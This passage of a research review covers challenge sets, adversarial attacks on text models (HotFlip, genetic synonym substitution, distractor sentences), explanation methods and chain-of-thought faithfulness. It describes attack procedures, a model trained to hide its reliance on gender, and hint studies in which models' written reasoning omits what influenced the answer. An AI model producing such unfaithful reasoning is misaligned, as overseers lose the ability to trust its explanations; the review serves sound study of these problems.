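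This does not prove that BERT had learned to reason from sentence structure, because it may have replaced one shortcut with another. In another experiment, the additional training data left out some types of example. BERT then rejected every valid inference from a passive sentence, probably because all the passive examples it had seen in the added data were invalid inferences.

### Items from experiments on people

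*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) takes its sentences from psycholinguistic experiments in which the brain's response about 400 milliseconds after a word differed from the completions people gave when they had time to think. In one experiment, the early response indicated that "bird" was a fitting end to both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a".

BERT behaved the same way, giving the true completion a higher probability than the false one in 100% of the affirmative sentences and 0% of the negated ones. It did much better on negated sentences that people might plausibly say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy", and BERT-large got all of these right. Ettinger suspects that such sentences are more common in the training text. People have little reason to write that a robin is not a tree, so a model that predicts text well may still give "bird" a higher probability than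 "tree" after "A robin is not a". The robin test is good evidence that BERT's predictions did not track truth, but weaker evidence about whether it could process "not". The test sets are also tiny, with only 18 subject nouns in the robin test.

A model can also prefer the right word by only a small margin. Another set tests whether a model gives a word a higher probability in the context it fits, such as "served" after "which customer the waitress had" rather than after "which waitress the customer had". BERT-large did so in 86.4% of items, but in only 43.2% when Ettinger required a difference in probability of at least 0.01. Among people, the average difference was 0.233.

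### BLiMP and CheckList

Most of these sets cover one phenomenon or a handful, but BLiMP covers 12 areas of English grammar. Warstadt and colleagues used templates to generate its 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs each. They gave a sample to crowd workers, whose majority choice matched the intended label 96.4% of the time. GPT-2, the best model they tested, scored 81.5%, and a 5-gram model scored 61.2%. GPT-2 was slightly better than individual people at matching determiners with nouns (93.3% against 92.2%), but much worse at recognising where a question word cannot move, as in "Which is John fixing bikes?" (70.6% against 84.9%).

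The templates sometimes produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues reply that both sentences in a pair are then equally odd, so only the grammar can explain the model's preference. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) still objects to the implausible meanings and to a lack of structural variety, which the reply does not address. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) points out that some constructions don't suit the method because they have no close ungrammatical counterpart.

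In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) focused on finished applications. Their method, CheckList, is a grid with abilities such as negation in the rows and three kinds of test in the columns. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not affect the answer. In a directional test, the tester makes a change that should either move the answer in a known direction or leave it the same. The table gives the failure rates of commercial services from late 2019 and two research models on three sentiment analysis tests.

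| Test | Microsoft (%) | Google (%) | Amazon (%) | BERT (%) | RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" is not negative | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Another place name changes nothing | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Adding "You are lame" does not make a message more positive | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

BERT and RoBERTa scored 92.7% and 94.8% on the standard test for this task, so the test did not reveal the large difference in how they handle negation. BERT's 94.6% failure rate on a set of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian" is less informative, because its training data had only positive and negative labels. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

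### Are hard cases fair?

Researchers choose the sentences in challenge sets because models are likely to fail on them, so one could object that no system should be expected to handle such a selection. Belinkov and Glass answer that whether this objection holds depends on the purpose of the test, and they suggest giving people the same items.

| Items | Best or typical model (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
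| Italian agreement, ordinary sentences | 92.1 | 94.5 |
| Italian agreement, nonsense | 85.5 | 88.4 |
| German subject-verb agreement in translation | 96.6 | 99.8 |
| BLiMP | 81.5 | 88.6 |
| HANS, where the shortcuts fail | Mostly below 10 | 77 |

In Italian, the score of 85.5% on nonsense sentences was close to the 88.4% that native speakers achieved. The models' and the speakers' preferences were also correlated from sentence to sentence.

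Crowd workers scored 76% overall on HANS, well below the 92% that workers from the same platform had reached on MultiNLI, so the items are hard. But the workers did about equally well whether the shortcuts worked (75%) or failed (77%), while almost all of the models' errors were on items where the shortcuts failed. The pattern of errors is therefore more informative than the average score. Three linguists scored 97%, so human scores also depend a lot on who takes the test.

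A test could also be unfair if the model could not have learned the answer from its training data. McCoy and colleagues partly guarded against this by using only verbs that occurred at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each construction they needed. Still, their additional training showed that the failures were largely due to the training data, so HANS is a better test of a model together with its training set than of the model's design.

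### Probing and behaviour compared

Unlike probes, behavioural tests work on any system, even one without vectors. They show what a model does but not how it does it. Probes have a different limitation, which is that they can find information that the model does not use.

Agarwal and colleagues compared 32 models, using BLiMP for both kinds of test. They recovered trees for its acceptable sentences with the structural probe and two other syntax probes, then tested whether models with more accurate trees also chose the acceptable sentence more often. The structural probe's accuracy explained about 5% of the variation between models, which was not statistically significant. The relationship was significant only for the agreement of words like "themselves". Agarwal and colleagues distrust this result because a control probe designed to ignore syntax also predicted the scores on one of BLiMP's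 topics.

They then checked single links between words for two hard topics, subject-verb agreement and questions and similar constructions. For agreement, they asked whether the probe connected the subject to its verb in the same sentences in which the model preferred the right verb form. In three of the four sets they examined, the two outcomes matched only 40 to 60% of the time for most models, while two coin tosses would match 50% of the time.

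So the two methods disagreed, but the disagreement supports only limited conclusions. Most models scored high on BLiMP as a whole, which left little variation to explain, and a model may encode a link in a form that a linear probe misses. Choosing a verb form also requires only the subject's number, not a syntax tree. When Giulianelli and colleagues probed an LSTM for number itself, the probes' errors correlated with the LSTM's wrong verb forms. A probe is probably more informative about behaviour when it tests for exactly the information that the behaviour requires.

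### Minimal pairs in 2025 and 2026

Minimal pairs have become the most common way to evaluate the syntax of language models, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). They now cover many more languages than when Belinkov and Glass complained of a shortage. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian set, lists counterparts of BLiMP for Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Dutch, Turkish, Irish and Italian. The largest multilingual set, *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), has 128,321 pairs in 101 languages, but it tests only agreement, and Indo-European languages dominate.

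Agreement has also become easy in well-resourced languages. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) reports that models with only 125 million parameters average 95.8% on MultiBLiMP's European languages. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) reports that, across 42 models, accuracy on MultiBLiMP rises with the amount of web text in a language and may fall when developers train a model further after pre-training.

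Models still differ on other phenomena. *BLiMPPI* (2026) uses 12,866 sentence pairs in 33 languages to test words like "any" and "ever", which mostly need a negation or a question. Gemma-3-27B did best, while mid-sized Llama and Qwen models did no better than the smallest neural models in the comparison, which were each trained on a single language. On a few Japanese phenomena, scores have been as low as 17%. A model that merely lacked the relevant knowledge should score around 50% by guessing, so something else, such as word frequency, probably leads it to choose the wrong sentence. *BLiMP-RO* notes that correcting for length and frequency can change results.

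One response is to return to the model's internal values. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) argues that a sentence's probability reflects both its grammaticality and how likely it is to occur, and tests a probe for grammaticality on BLiMP. It also tests the probe on pairs of sentences that differ in plausibility, where a probe that detects only grammar should do badly.

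Researchers can also ask a chat system whether a sentence is grammatical. Dentella and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models did poorly on this test. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) replies that on the same sentences, arranged as minimal pairs, models scored at or near the maximum for most phenomena. The exception was nested clauses, on which people also scored near chance. Critics object that comparing probabilities is not the task people perform when they judge a sentence. Both methods are legitimate, but they measure different abilities, since a model can give the grammatical sentence a higher probability without being able to say correctly whether it is grammatical.

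Labels can also be unreliable because speakers do not always share the contrast that a template is supposed to produce. Benchmark designers therefore have people check the pairs, though some might now use language models instead. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested the use of models on 348 pairs from BLiMP and 1,693 in Quebec French, all with individual human judgements. The resulting benchmarks were easier for models, presumably because a model that checks the pairs tends to reject those that similar models get wrong.

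*M-GATE* (2026) selects grammar items that are difficult for current frontier models, and linguists check the answers. Choosing items this way keeps a test useful as models improve, but a low score cannot show how often a model makes mistakes in ordinary text.

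## Adversarial examples in text

Unlike a challenge set, which is the same for every model, an *adversarial example* is made for a particular model. The researcher starts with an input that the model handles correctly and looks for a small change that alters the model's answer but not the correct one. By 2013, computer-vision researchers had found changes to images that were too small for people to notice but made a classifier mistake one object for another. NLP researchers soon tried the same with text.

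### A minimisation that suits images better than text

Belinkov and Glass define the search as a minimisation. If a model $f$ gives the input $x$ the label $l$, the adversarial example is the closest input $x'$ that receives a different label $l'$:

$$\min_{x'} \lVert x - x' \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = l,\quad f(x') = l',\quad l' \neq l$$

For images, $x$ is a list of pixel values. The distance between two images depends on the differences between their pixel values, and the gradient of the model's error gives the direction in which to change each value.

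Adversarial examples are difficult to construct in text because the size of a change is hard to measure and words are discrete, which makes gradients hard to use. Changing one word can turn "The film was good" into "The film was fine" or "The film was bad", so the number of changed words does not measure how much the meaning has changed. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in a number, but no word lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "fine". An attacker can shift the word's embedding slightly instead, but the new vector may not correspond to any word.

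The formula also omits the condition that the new label must be wrong. This hardly matters for images, where an invisible change cannot turn a cat into a dog. In text, replacing "good" with "bad" satisfies the formula, but the model's new answer may be correct because the meaning has changed. Madsen and colleagues therefore distinguish adversarial examples, which keep the correct label, from counterfactuals, which change it.

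### Four criteria

Belinkov and Glass classify attacks by the adversary's knowledge, the attack's aim, the unit of text changed and the attacked model's task. In a *white-box* attack, the adversary has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. A *black-box* attack is made without the parameters, though many such attacks still need the model's confidence in each answer. A *targeted* attack aims to produce one specific wrong answer, while a *non-targeted* attack succeeds with any wrong answer. The unit changed can be a letter, a word or a sentence.

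Most of the attacks in the survey were non-targeted and changed letters or words. The attacked models mainly did classification, reading comprehension or translation, and few researchers had attacked models for simpler tasks such as morphological tagging.

### Flipping letters

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use gradients on text. Their classifier read news articles letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. It received each letter as a one-hot vector, so replacing the letter $a$ with $b$ at position $i$ moves the 1 from one place in the vector to another. The estimated increase in the model's error $J$ is

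$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{i,b}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{i,a}}$$

A 300-character article with a 70-character alphabet has 300 × 69 = 20,700 possible single-character flips. Testing them all would mean running the model 20,700 times, whereas one run and one gradient computation can estimate each flip's effect. These estimates are inexact because gradients are accurate only for small changes, and a flip is a large one. To combine several flips, the attack keeps the ten best partial solutions at each stage.

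The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when success required the classifier to be at least 90% confident in the wrong topic. At a 50% threshold, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. In one article about the South African township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the classifier from "World" (57% confidence) to "Science/Technology" (95%). The changes hardly affected human readers, whose median accuracy was 87.49% on the original articles and 85.71% on the altered ones.

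The same method was much less effective against a film-review classifier that processed whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and found adversarial examples with one or two changed words for 2% of the reviews.

### Replacing words

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, changed more words and needed no gradients. Their black-box attack is a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate texts over several generations:

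1. Pick a word in the original text and find its eight nearest neighbours in an embedding space adjusted to bring synonyms together.
2. Keep the four that fit the context best according to a language model, and insert the one that most raises the probability of the target label.
3. Repeat this from the original text to get 60 variants.
4. If no variant has fooled the model, keep the best one and fill the rest of the next generation by combining pairs of variants, taking each word from one parent or the other. The higher a variant's probability of the target label, the more likely it is to be a parent. Change another word in each result, and continue for up to 20 generations.

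The attack reversed an LSTM's classification of 97% of film reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average. One review contained the phrase "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The LSTM classified it as positive after the attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" and "horrifying" and made two other changes. On natural language inference, the attack succeeded in 70% of cases. It was a targeted attack, meant to turn "entailment" into "contradiction" or the reverse. Belinkov and Glass say that targeted attacks typically require the model's parameters, but this one did not.

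### Adding a sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested models that answer questions by selecting words from a Wikipedia paragraph. They added a distracting sentence to each paragraph and left the rest unchanged. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", a program changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", chose "Central Park" as a fake answer and produced "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers corrected the grammar and discarded sentences that contradicted the right answer. The attack then added whichever remaining sentence lowered the model's score the most.

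Across 16 published models, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but the attack picked the worst of up to five results, so ordinary mistakes also lowered their scores. With one randomly chosen sentence, people scored 89.2.

Jia and Liang's attack does not fit the minimisation well, because adding a whole sentence is not a minimal change. It also exploits the opposite weakness to HotFlip, which works because a model is *oversensitive* to a change that does not matter. Jia and Liang call the models they attack *overstable*, because the models treat a sentence about NBC as if it were about ABC.

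*Adversarial training*, or training on adversarial examples, seemed to protect one model mainly against the attack it was trained on. The model's score under that attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But it scored only 39.2 when Jia and Liang moved the distracting sentence from the end of the paragraph to the start and used different fake answers. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers.

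### Typing errors

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) added random typing errors to the source text, such as replacing one letter in every word with a neighbouring key, rather than searching for harmful changes. They also collected real misspellings from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, and used them to replace the correct words wherever an error was recorded. The table gives BLEU scores for translation from German to English.

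| Input to the system | Clean text | Two letters swapped | Keyboard typos | Real misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors built from letters | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Single letters | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| Pieces of words | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 10.68 |

Real misspellings look less harmful than typos, but they affected only about 40% of the German words. Training the first of these systems on a mixture of error types made it robust to all of them.

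Later translation systems are far more robust to swaps. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) estimated how many points a system would lose on COMET, a measure of translation quality, if every word contained a swap. From German to English, a conventional system trained on one language pair lost 65.8 points and GPT-3.5 lost 4.4, although their scores on clean text were less than two points apart. The open models in the study had become more robust without being trained specifically for it. Size and multilingual training do not fully explain the improvement, since one multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters did nearly as badly as the conventional systems.

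Typos still cause trouble for smaller open models on tasks that require reasoning. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models with up to 13 billion parameters. The Qwen models' average accuracy on mathematics problems fell from around 40% to around 27% at the highest rate of typos, while a 10% rate barely affected them on natural language inference.

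### Did the meaning survive?

An attack on text succeeds only if the correct output stays the same, and a program cannot easily check this. Some researchers limited the number of edits, and others required the old and new words to have similar embeddings. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, notes that few of the studies it reviewed took care to preserve the correct output.

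Alzantot and colleagues asked volunteers to label the altered reviews, and the volunteers chose the original label 92.3% of the time. The volunteers also rated how much each review had changed, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23. The researchers call this a small difference, but it is close to the middle of the scale.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether the changes preserved meaning, by asking people to rate their agreement that they did from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The genetic attack scored 2.70, and TextFooler, a faster attack that also substitutes synonyms, scored 3.28. In one example, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Morris and colleagues then gave TextFooler stricter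 similarity thresholds and a grammar checker, and ran it against BERT again.

| Reviews | Meaning preserved, before → after (1 to 5) | Attack success, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB films | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0 → 13.9 |
| Yelp businesses | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2 → 5.3 |
| Rotten Tomatoes films | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6 → 10.6 |

They conclude that models are fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. However, some of the successful attacks that the strict automatic thresholds ruled out were valid, because such thresholds also reject harmless replacements, and a negative review can change somewhat in meaning and still be negative.

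Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured how often people still gave altered reviews their original label. They showed 378 people original reviews and reviews altered by nine attacks that replace words. People gave 28.14% of the altered reviews a different label from the original. They also mislabelled 11.22% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for an increase of about 17 percentage points.

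The average combines very different results for different attacks. People labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's reviews correctly and 84.2% of those from a faster version of the genetic attack, neither significantly below the 88.78% for unaltered reviews. For BAE and CLARE, the figure was 55.4%, little better than guessing. Both attacks use a masked language model like BERT to suggest replacements that fit the context, and "bad" often fits as well as "good".

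Participants also judged 60.3% of the altered reviews to be computer-altered. This is a serious defect in an attack meant to go unnoticed by human readers, but it matters less to a researcher studying the model, who mainly needs the correct answer to stay the same.

### What a failure says about the model

Belinkov and Glass included adversarial examples in their survey because understanding a model includes understanding how it fails. Developers of interpretation software shared this view, and *AllenNLP Interpret* (2019) offered the HotFlip attack alongside heat maps of important words.

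Adversarial examples have one advantage over probes. If changing a word changes the answer, the model must use something about that word. But the example does not show which property the model uses. When "horrific" replaces "terrible", the LSTM may be reacting to a rarer word, to one that appeared in favourable reviews of horror films, or to an accident of its training. Madsen and colleagues add that the usual methods give no control over the direction of the search. A search may find that a harmless synonym changes the answer, when it would be more useful to learn that changing "women's chess club" to "men's chess club" does.

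Research on images has not settled what generally causes adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute them to patterns that predict the label but are brittle and incomprehensible to people. On that account, a failure reveals something the model relies on. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some examples exploit no such pattern and are blind spots of one set of weights. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that networks are vulnerable because they store more features than they have neurons, and note that there is still no consensus.

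Jia and Liang's attack is more informative because it tests the specific suspicion that models match words instead of reading the sentence. When the four models they studied closely failed, 96.6% of the wrong answers came from the added sentence. The attack also failed more often when the question repeated a phrase from the original paragraph. Both results suggest word matching, much as the errors on HANS did for inference.

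Ebrahimi and colleagues looked inside their classifier to explain its error. After changing one character turned "local" into "loral", the nearest word vectors were those of "moral" and "coral", so the classifier was probably processing it as a different word. The wrong label alone could not have suggested this mechanism.

### From analysis to security

Adversarial research had always also aimed to protect systems such as spam filters from people trying to evade them. As chat models spread, this became its main aim. Researchers now mostly ask whether someone can make a model produce harmful content despite its safeguards, and how to prevent it.

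Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. The minimisation no longer applies, because a chat model should not produce harmful content for any input, however far it is from an ordinary one. Success now depends on a judgement about whether a piece of text is harmful, rather than on a wrong label. Many of the most widely used models are also closed, and their developers may update them without notice, so researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment. Without the parameters, researchers also cannot examine the model to find out why it failed.

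## Local or global, post-hoc or self-explaining

An adversarial example shows that a model's answer depends on some detail of the input, but rarely shows why. Five of the nine surveys cover methods that try to explain a model's answers. The first, by Danilevsky and colleagues, sorts these methods along two axes. The axes come from two general surveys of explainable AI published in 2018, one by Guidotti and colleagues and the other by Adadi and Berrada.

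Explanations differ in scope and in how they are produced. A *local* explanation accounts for a single prediction, such as why a classifier called a review negative. A *global* explanation describes how the model makes predictions on any input. A *self-explaining* method produces the explanation while making the prediction, while a *post-hoc* method needs an extra operation afterwards. A decision tree is global and self-explaining, since anyone can read its rules. The table shows how the 50 papers in the survey fit these categories.

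| | Post-hoc | Self-explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 11 papers, for example fitting a simple model around one prediction | 35 papers, for example showing attention weights |
| Global | 3 papers, for example deriving a taxonomy from learned embeddings | 1 paper, on learning readable rules for negation |

### Why so few explanations are global

The bottom row is nearly empty partly because Danilevsky and colleagues left out work on a model's general behaviour, which includes most probing. A probe that finds tense in a translation encoder describes the model as a whole and requires an extra step, so it would otherwise count as a global post-hoc method. The excluded work is hard to distinguish from global explanations, which are also supposed to describe the model independently of any input.

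Their search of paper titles also played a part. El Zini and Awad point out that papers on how models process language are often not tagged with the usual keywords. Another reason, according to Danilevsky and colleagues, is that researchers seldom advertise rule-based systems and decision trees as explainable because everyone knows they are. They regret this because transparent models would be useful for testing explanation methods. If the true decision process is known, one can check whether a method recovers it.

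### Two post-hoc methods

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains one prediction by imitating the model in the neighbourhood of one input:

1. Make many versions of the text by deleting random words.
2. Run the original model on each version and record the probability of the label.
3. Give more weight to the versions that are closer to the original text.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts these probabilities from the words that are present. Its weights are the explanation.

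Here is an invented example with a sentiment classifier, in which only "not" and "good" can be deleted:

| Version | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| The film was not good | 0.2 |
| The film was good | 0.9 |
| The film was not | 0.3 |
| The film was | 0.5 |

If all four versions count equally, the best linear fit starts at 0.625, subtracts 0.45 if "not" is present and adds 0.15 if "good" is. According to this explanation, "good" made the review look more positive. Yet deleting "good" from the actual review raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.3. A linear model cannot represent that "not" reverses the effect of "good". Giving more weight to versions closer to the actual review, as LIME does, makes this error smaller.

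LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any classifier. Danilevsky and colleagues warn that the simple model it fits, called a *surrogate*, may reach its predictions by a completely different mechanism from the original model. Deleting words can also produce nonsense such as "The film was not". Lyu and colleagues note that a model may lose confidence in such a text because it is unlike the training data, rather than because the missing word was important.

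*Gradient saliency* uses the inside of the model instead. The researcher takes the model's score $o$ for the predicted label and computes how fast it changes with each number in each word's embedding. One backward pass through the network gives all these derivatives. A word with a 300-dimensional embedding has 300 of them, which can be combined into one score, for instance by taking the length of the vector they form:

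$$s_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial o}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of word $i$. This is much faster than running the model on hundreds of altered texts, but a derivative describes only the effect of very small changes to the input. If the model is already almost certain, the score may be flat around the input, and a word can get a saliency near zero even though deleting it would reverse the answer. Integrated gradients, a method introduced by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan in 2017, reduces this problem by adding up the derivatives at points between a neutral input and the real one. Dai and colleagues used this method to search for knowledge neurons.

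### Rationales that the model selects

A *rationale* is a short piece of the input that is supposed to be enough for the prediction. In 2016, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola built a model that has to choose its own rationale before it can answer. Luo and colleagues count this among the first work on rationales in NLP. One network, the selector, reads the whole text and gives each word $t$ a value $z_t$ of 1 (keep) or 0 (delete). A second network, the predictor, sees only the words that are left. The two train together to minimise

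$$\lVert \hat{y}(z) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the error of the prediction $\hat{y}$. The second penalises long rationales, and the third penalises scattered ones, since it grows each time the selection starts or stops. Keeping or deleting a word is a yes-or-no choice, so the error has no gradient with respect to it. Lei and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, which makes a selection more likely if it led to a good result. They tested the model on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. Although the training data did not mark the relevant passages, the model could pick out a phrase such as "the hop smell was excellent and enticing" for the smell rating.

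This design guarantees that the predictor cannot use a deleted word directly. But the selector processes the full text, so it could encode the label in its choice of which tokens to keep. If it kept a comma from every bad review and a full stop from every good one, the predictions could be perfect even though the rationales were useless. Danilevsky and colleagues do not cite this paper, probably because its title, *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, contains none of the words they searched for.

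### Is attention self-explaining?

Danilevsky and colleagues classify attention as self-explaining because the model computes the weights while making its prediction. They add that "the jury is still out" on how much attention explains, since experiments in 2019 showed very different weights leading to the same prediction. The label therefore describes when the weights are computed and does not guarantee that they explain anything. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" need to be verified, and that researchers should hold such models to the same standard as post-hoc methods.

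The boundary between post-hoc and self-explaining methods is also hard to apply. Gradient saliency appears in both columns of the survey, although it always needs a backward pass after the prediction. Two papers by Croce and colleagues both trace a decision back through the network to present similar training examples, but the survey classifies the 2018 paper as post-hoc and the 2019 paper as self-explaining. A paper by Sydorova and colleagues contains methods of both types, but the survey allows only one main label per paper.

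These choices affect the totals. Lyu and colleagues class both attention analysis and gradients as post-hoc. Reclassifying all 22 self-explaining papers on feature importance as post-hoc would give 33 local post-hoc papers and 13 local self-explaining ones. The 33 is an upper limit, since some of the 22 use specially designed architectures. Still, the survey is poor evidence that most explanation methods of the 2010s were self-explaining.

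### How the other surveys changed the scheme

Madsen and colleagues add a level between local and global, for explanations of a whole class. Such an explanation might show how much a film's genre affects whether a model classifies reviews as positive. They list only one method of this type. They order methods mainly by the form of the explanation, from highlighted words through altered examples and written sentences to general rules. They expect more abstract explanations to be easier to understand but to reflect the model less closely. They admit that abstraction and scope don't always go together, since printing all of a model's weights would be a global explanation with no abstraction.

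Luo and colleagues cover only local methods, but one of their three categories is probing. Probing does not fit, because a probe's accuracy is an average over many sentences and does not explain any single decision. They do concede that probes are useful to researchers rather than ordinary users, and that a model may not use what a probe finds.

El Zini and Awad classify methods by whether they explain the input embeddings, the internal processing or the final decision, so studies of embeddings and hidden states fit naturally into their scheme. Lyu and colleagues keep time and scope as two of six properties, but group methods into five families by technique and discuss how faithful each family is. They also distinguish what a model knows from why it made a prediction, and count only answers to the second question as explanations.

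| Survey | Attention weights | Probing classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Danilevsky and colleagues | Local, self-explaining | Mostly out of scope |
| Madsen and colleagues | Local, intrinsic to the model | Global, post-hoc |
| Luo and colleagues | Local, built in | Local, post-hoc |
| El Zini and Awad | Processing level | Processing level |
| Lyu and colleagues | Post-hoc, local or global | Not an explanation of a prediction |

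Lyu and colleagues' treatment of probing is the most convincing, because their definition of an explanation distinguishes between information that can be decoded from a model and information the model uses. Their scheme is also the most helpful for deciding whether to trust an explanation, which neither the local/global nor the post-hoc/self-explaining distinction can settle.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

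Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extremes. A printout of all the model's weights is perfectly faithful, but nobody can understand it. An explanation made by asking people for their own reasons and presenting these as the model's would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

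An explanation that is plausible but not faithful is dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who relies on a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and who mistakes the accompanying explanation for the program's real reasoning. People can also produce such explanations on purpose. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to put little attention on words like "he" and "she" while it still relied on gender.

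An explanation may be unfaithful even if it helps its users. In another of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, although none of the highlighted words affected the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

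By this standard, the evaluations covered by the 2020 survey were weak. Besides the 32 papers with no evaluation or only an informal one, 12 compared explanations with a ground truth and 9 asked between 1 and 25 people to assess them (some did both). Comparing explanations with passages that people have marked as important mostly measures plausibility, as do people's ratings.

Danilevsky and colleagues end with three directions for research:

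- clearer terms for what counts as an explanation, and for whom
- more and better evaluation, especially by people
- harder questions about whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

More evaluation by people would help with the first two aims, but on Jacovi and Goldberg's argument it would do nothing for the third.

Deleting words from the input can test an explanation's faithfulness without human judges. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two such scores in 2019. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the label's probability when the words highlighted by the explanation are deleted, and *sufficiency* is the drop when only those words are kept. If the probability is 0.90 for the full text, 0.40 without the highlighted words and 0.85 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Such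 tests can conflict, however, and Luo and colleagues cite a case in which sufficiency and another erasure test gave opposite results for LIME on the same dataset.

Other tests rest on doubtful assumptions. One is that two models with identical outputs must have the same explanation. Lyu and colleagues reject this by pointing to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list in different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg add that every explanation simplifies, so it is always possible to find an input on which it fails. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input than declare it faithful or not.

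### The written reasoning of current models

Danilevsky and colleagues also asked how much of the process from input to answer an explanation covers. They compared two systems for mathematical word problems. One showed the sequence of operations behind its answer but not how it had derived them from the text, and the other also explained the steps in writing. Large language models now routinely write out such steps before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. This is a local, self-explaining method, since the model produces the text as part of producing its answer.

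A chain of thought lacks the barrier in Lei and colleagues' design, however. Their predictor saw only the rationale, while a language model can still read the question when it writes its answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, therefore distinguish a path from the prompt $P$ through the reasoning $C$ to the answer $A$ from a shortcut that leads straight from $P$ to $A$. They set three conditions for faithful reasoning:

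- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning leaves little doubt about the answer, so $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
- **Completeness:** once the reasoning is known, the prompt says almost nothing more about the answer, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar criteria and describes ways models violate them. For instance, a model may miscalculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value, 13, in a later step without comment. Anyone following the written steps would get a different answer, so part of the calculation must have happened outside those steps.

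They also cite a study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly using features that work like a lookup table, but described the method of carrying digits taught at school. This is weaker evidence about chains of thought, because the description was a post-hoc explanation, given when the model was asked how it had got its answer.

In most measurements, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. Chen and colleagues ran the best-known version in 2025. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated it with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six types of hint.

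| Study | Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39 |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7 |
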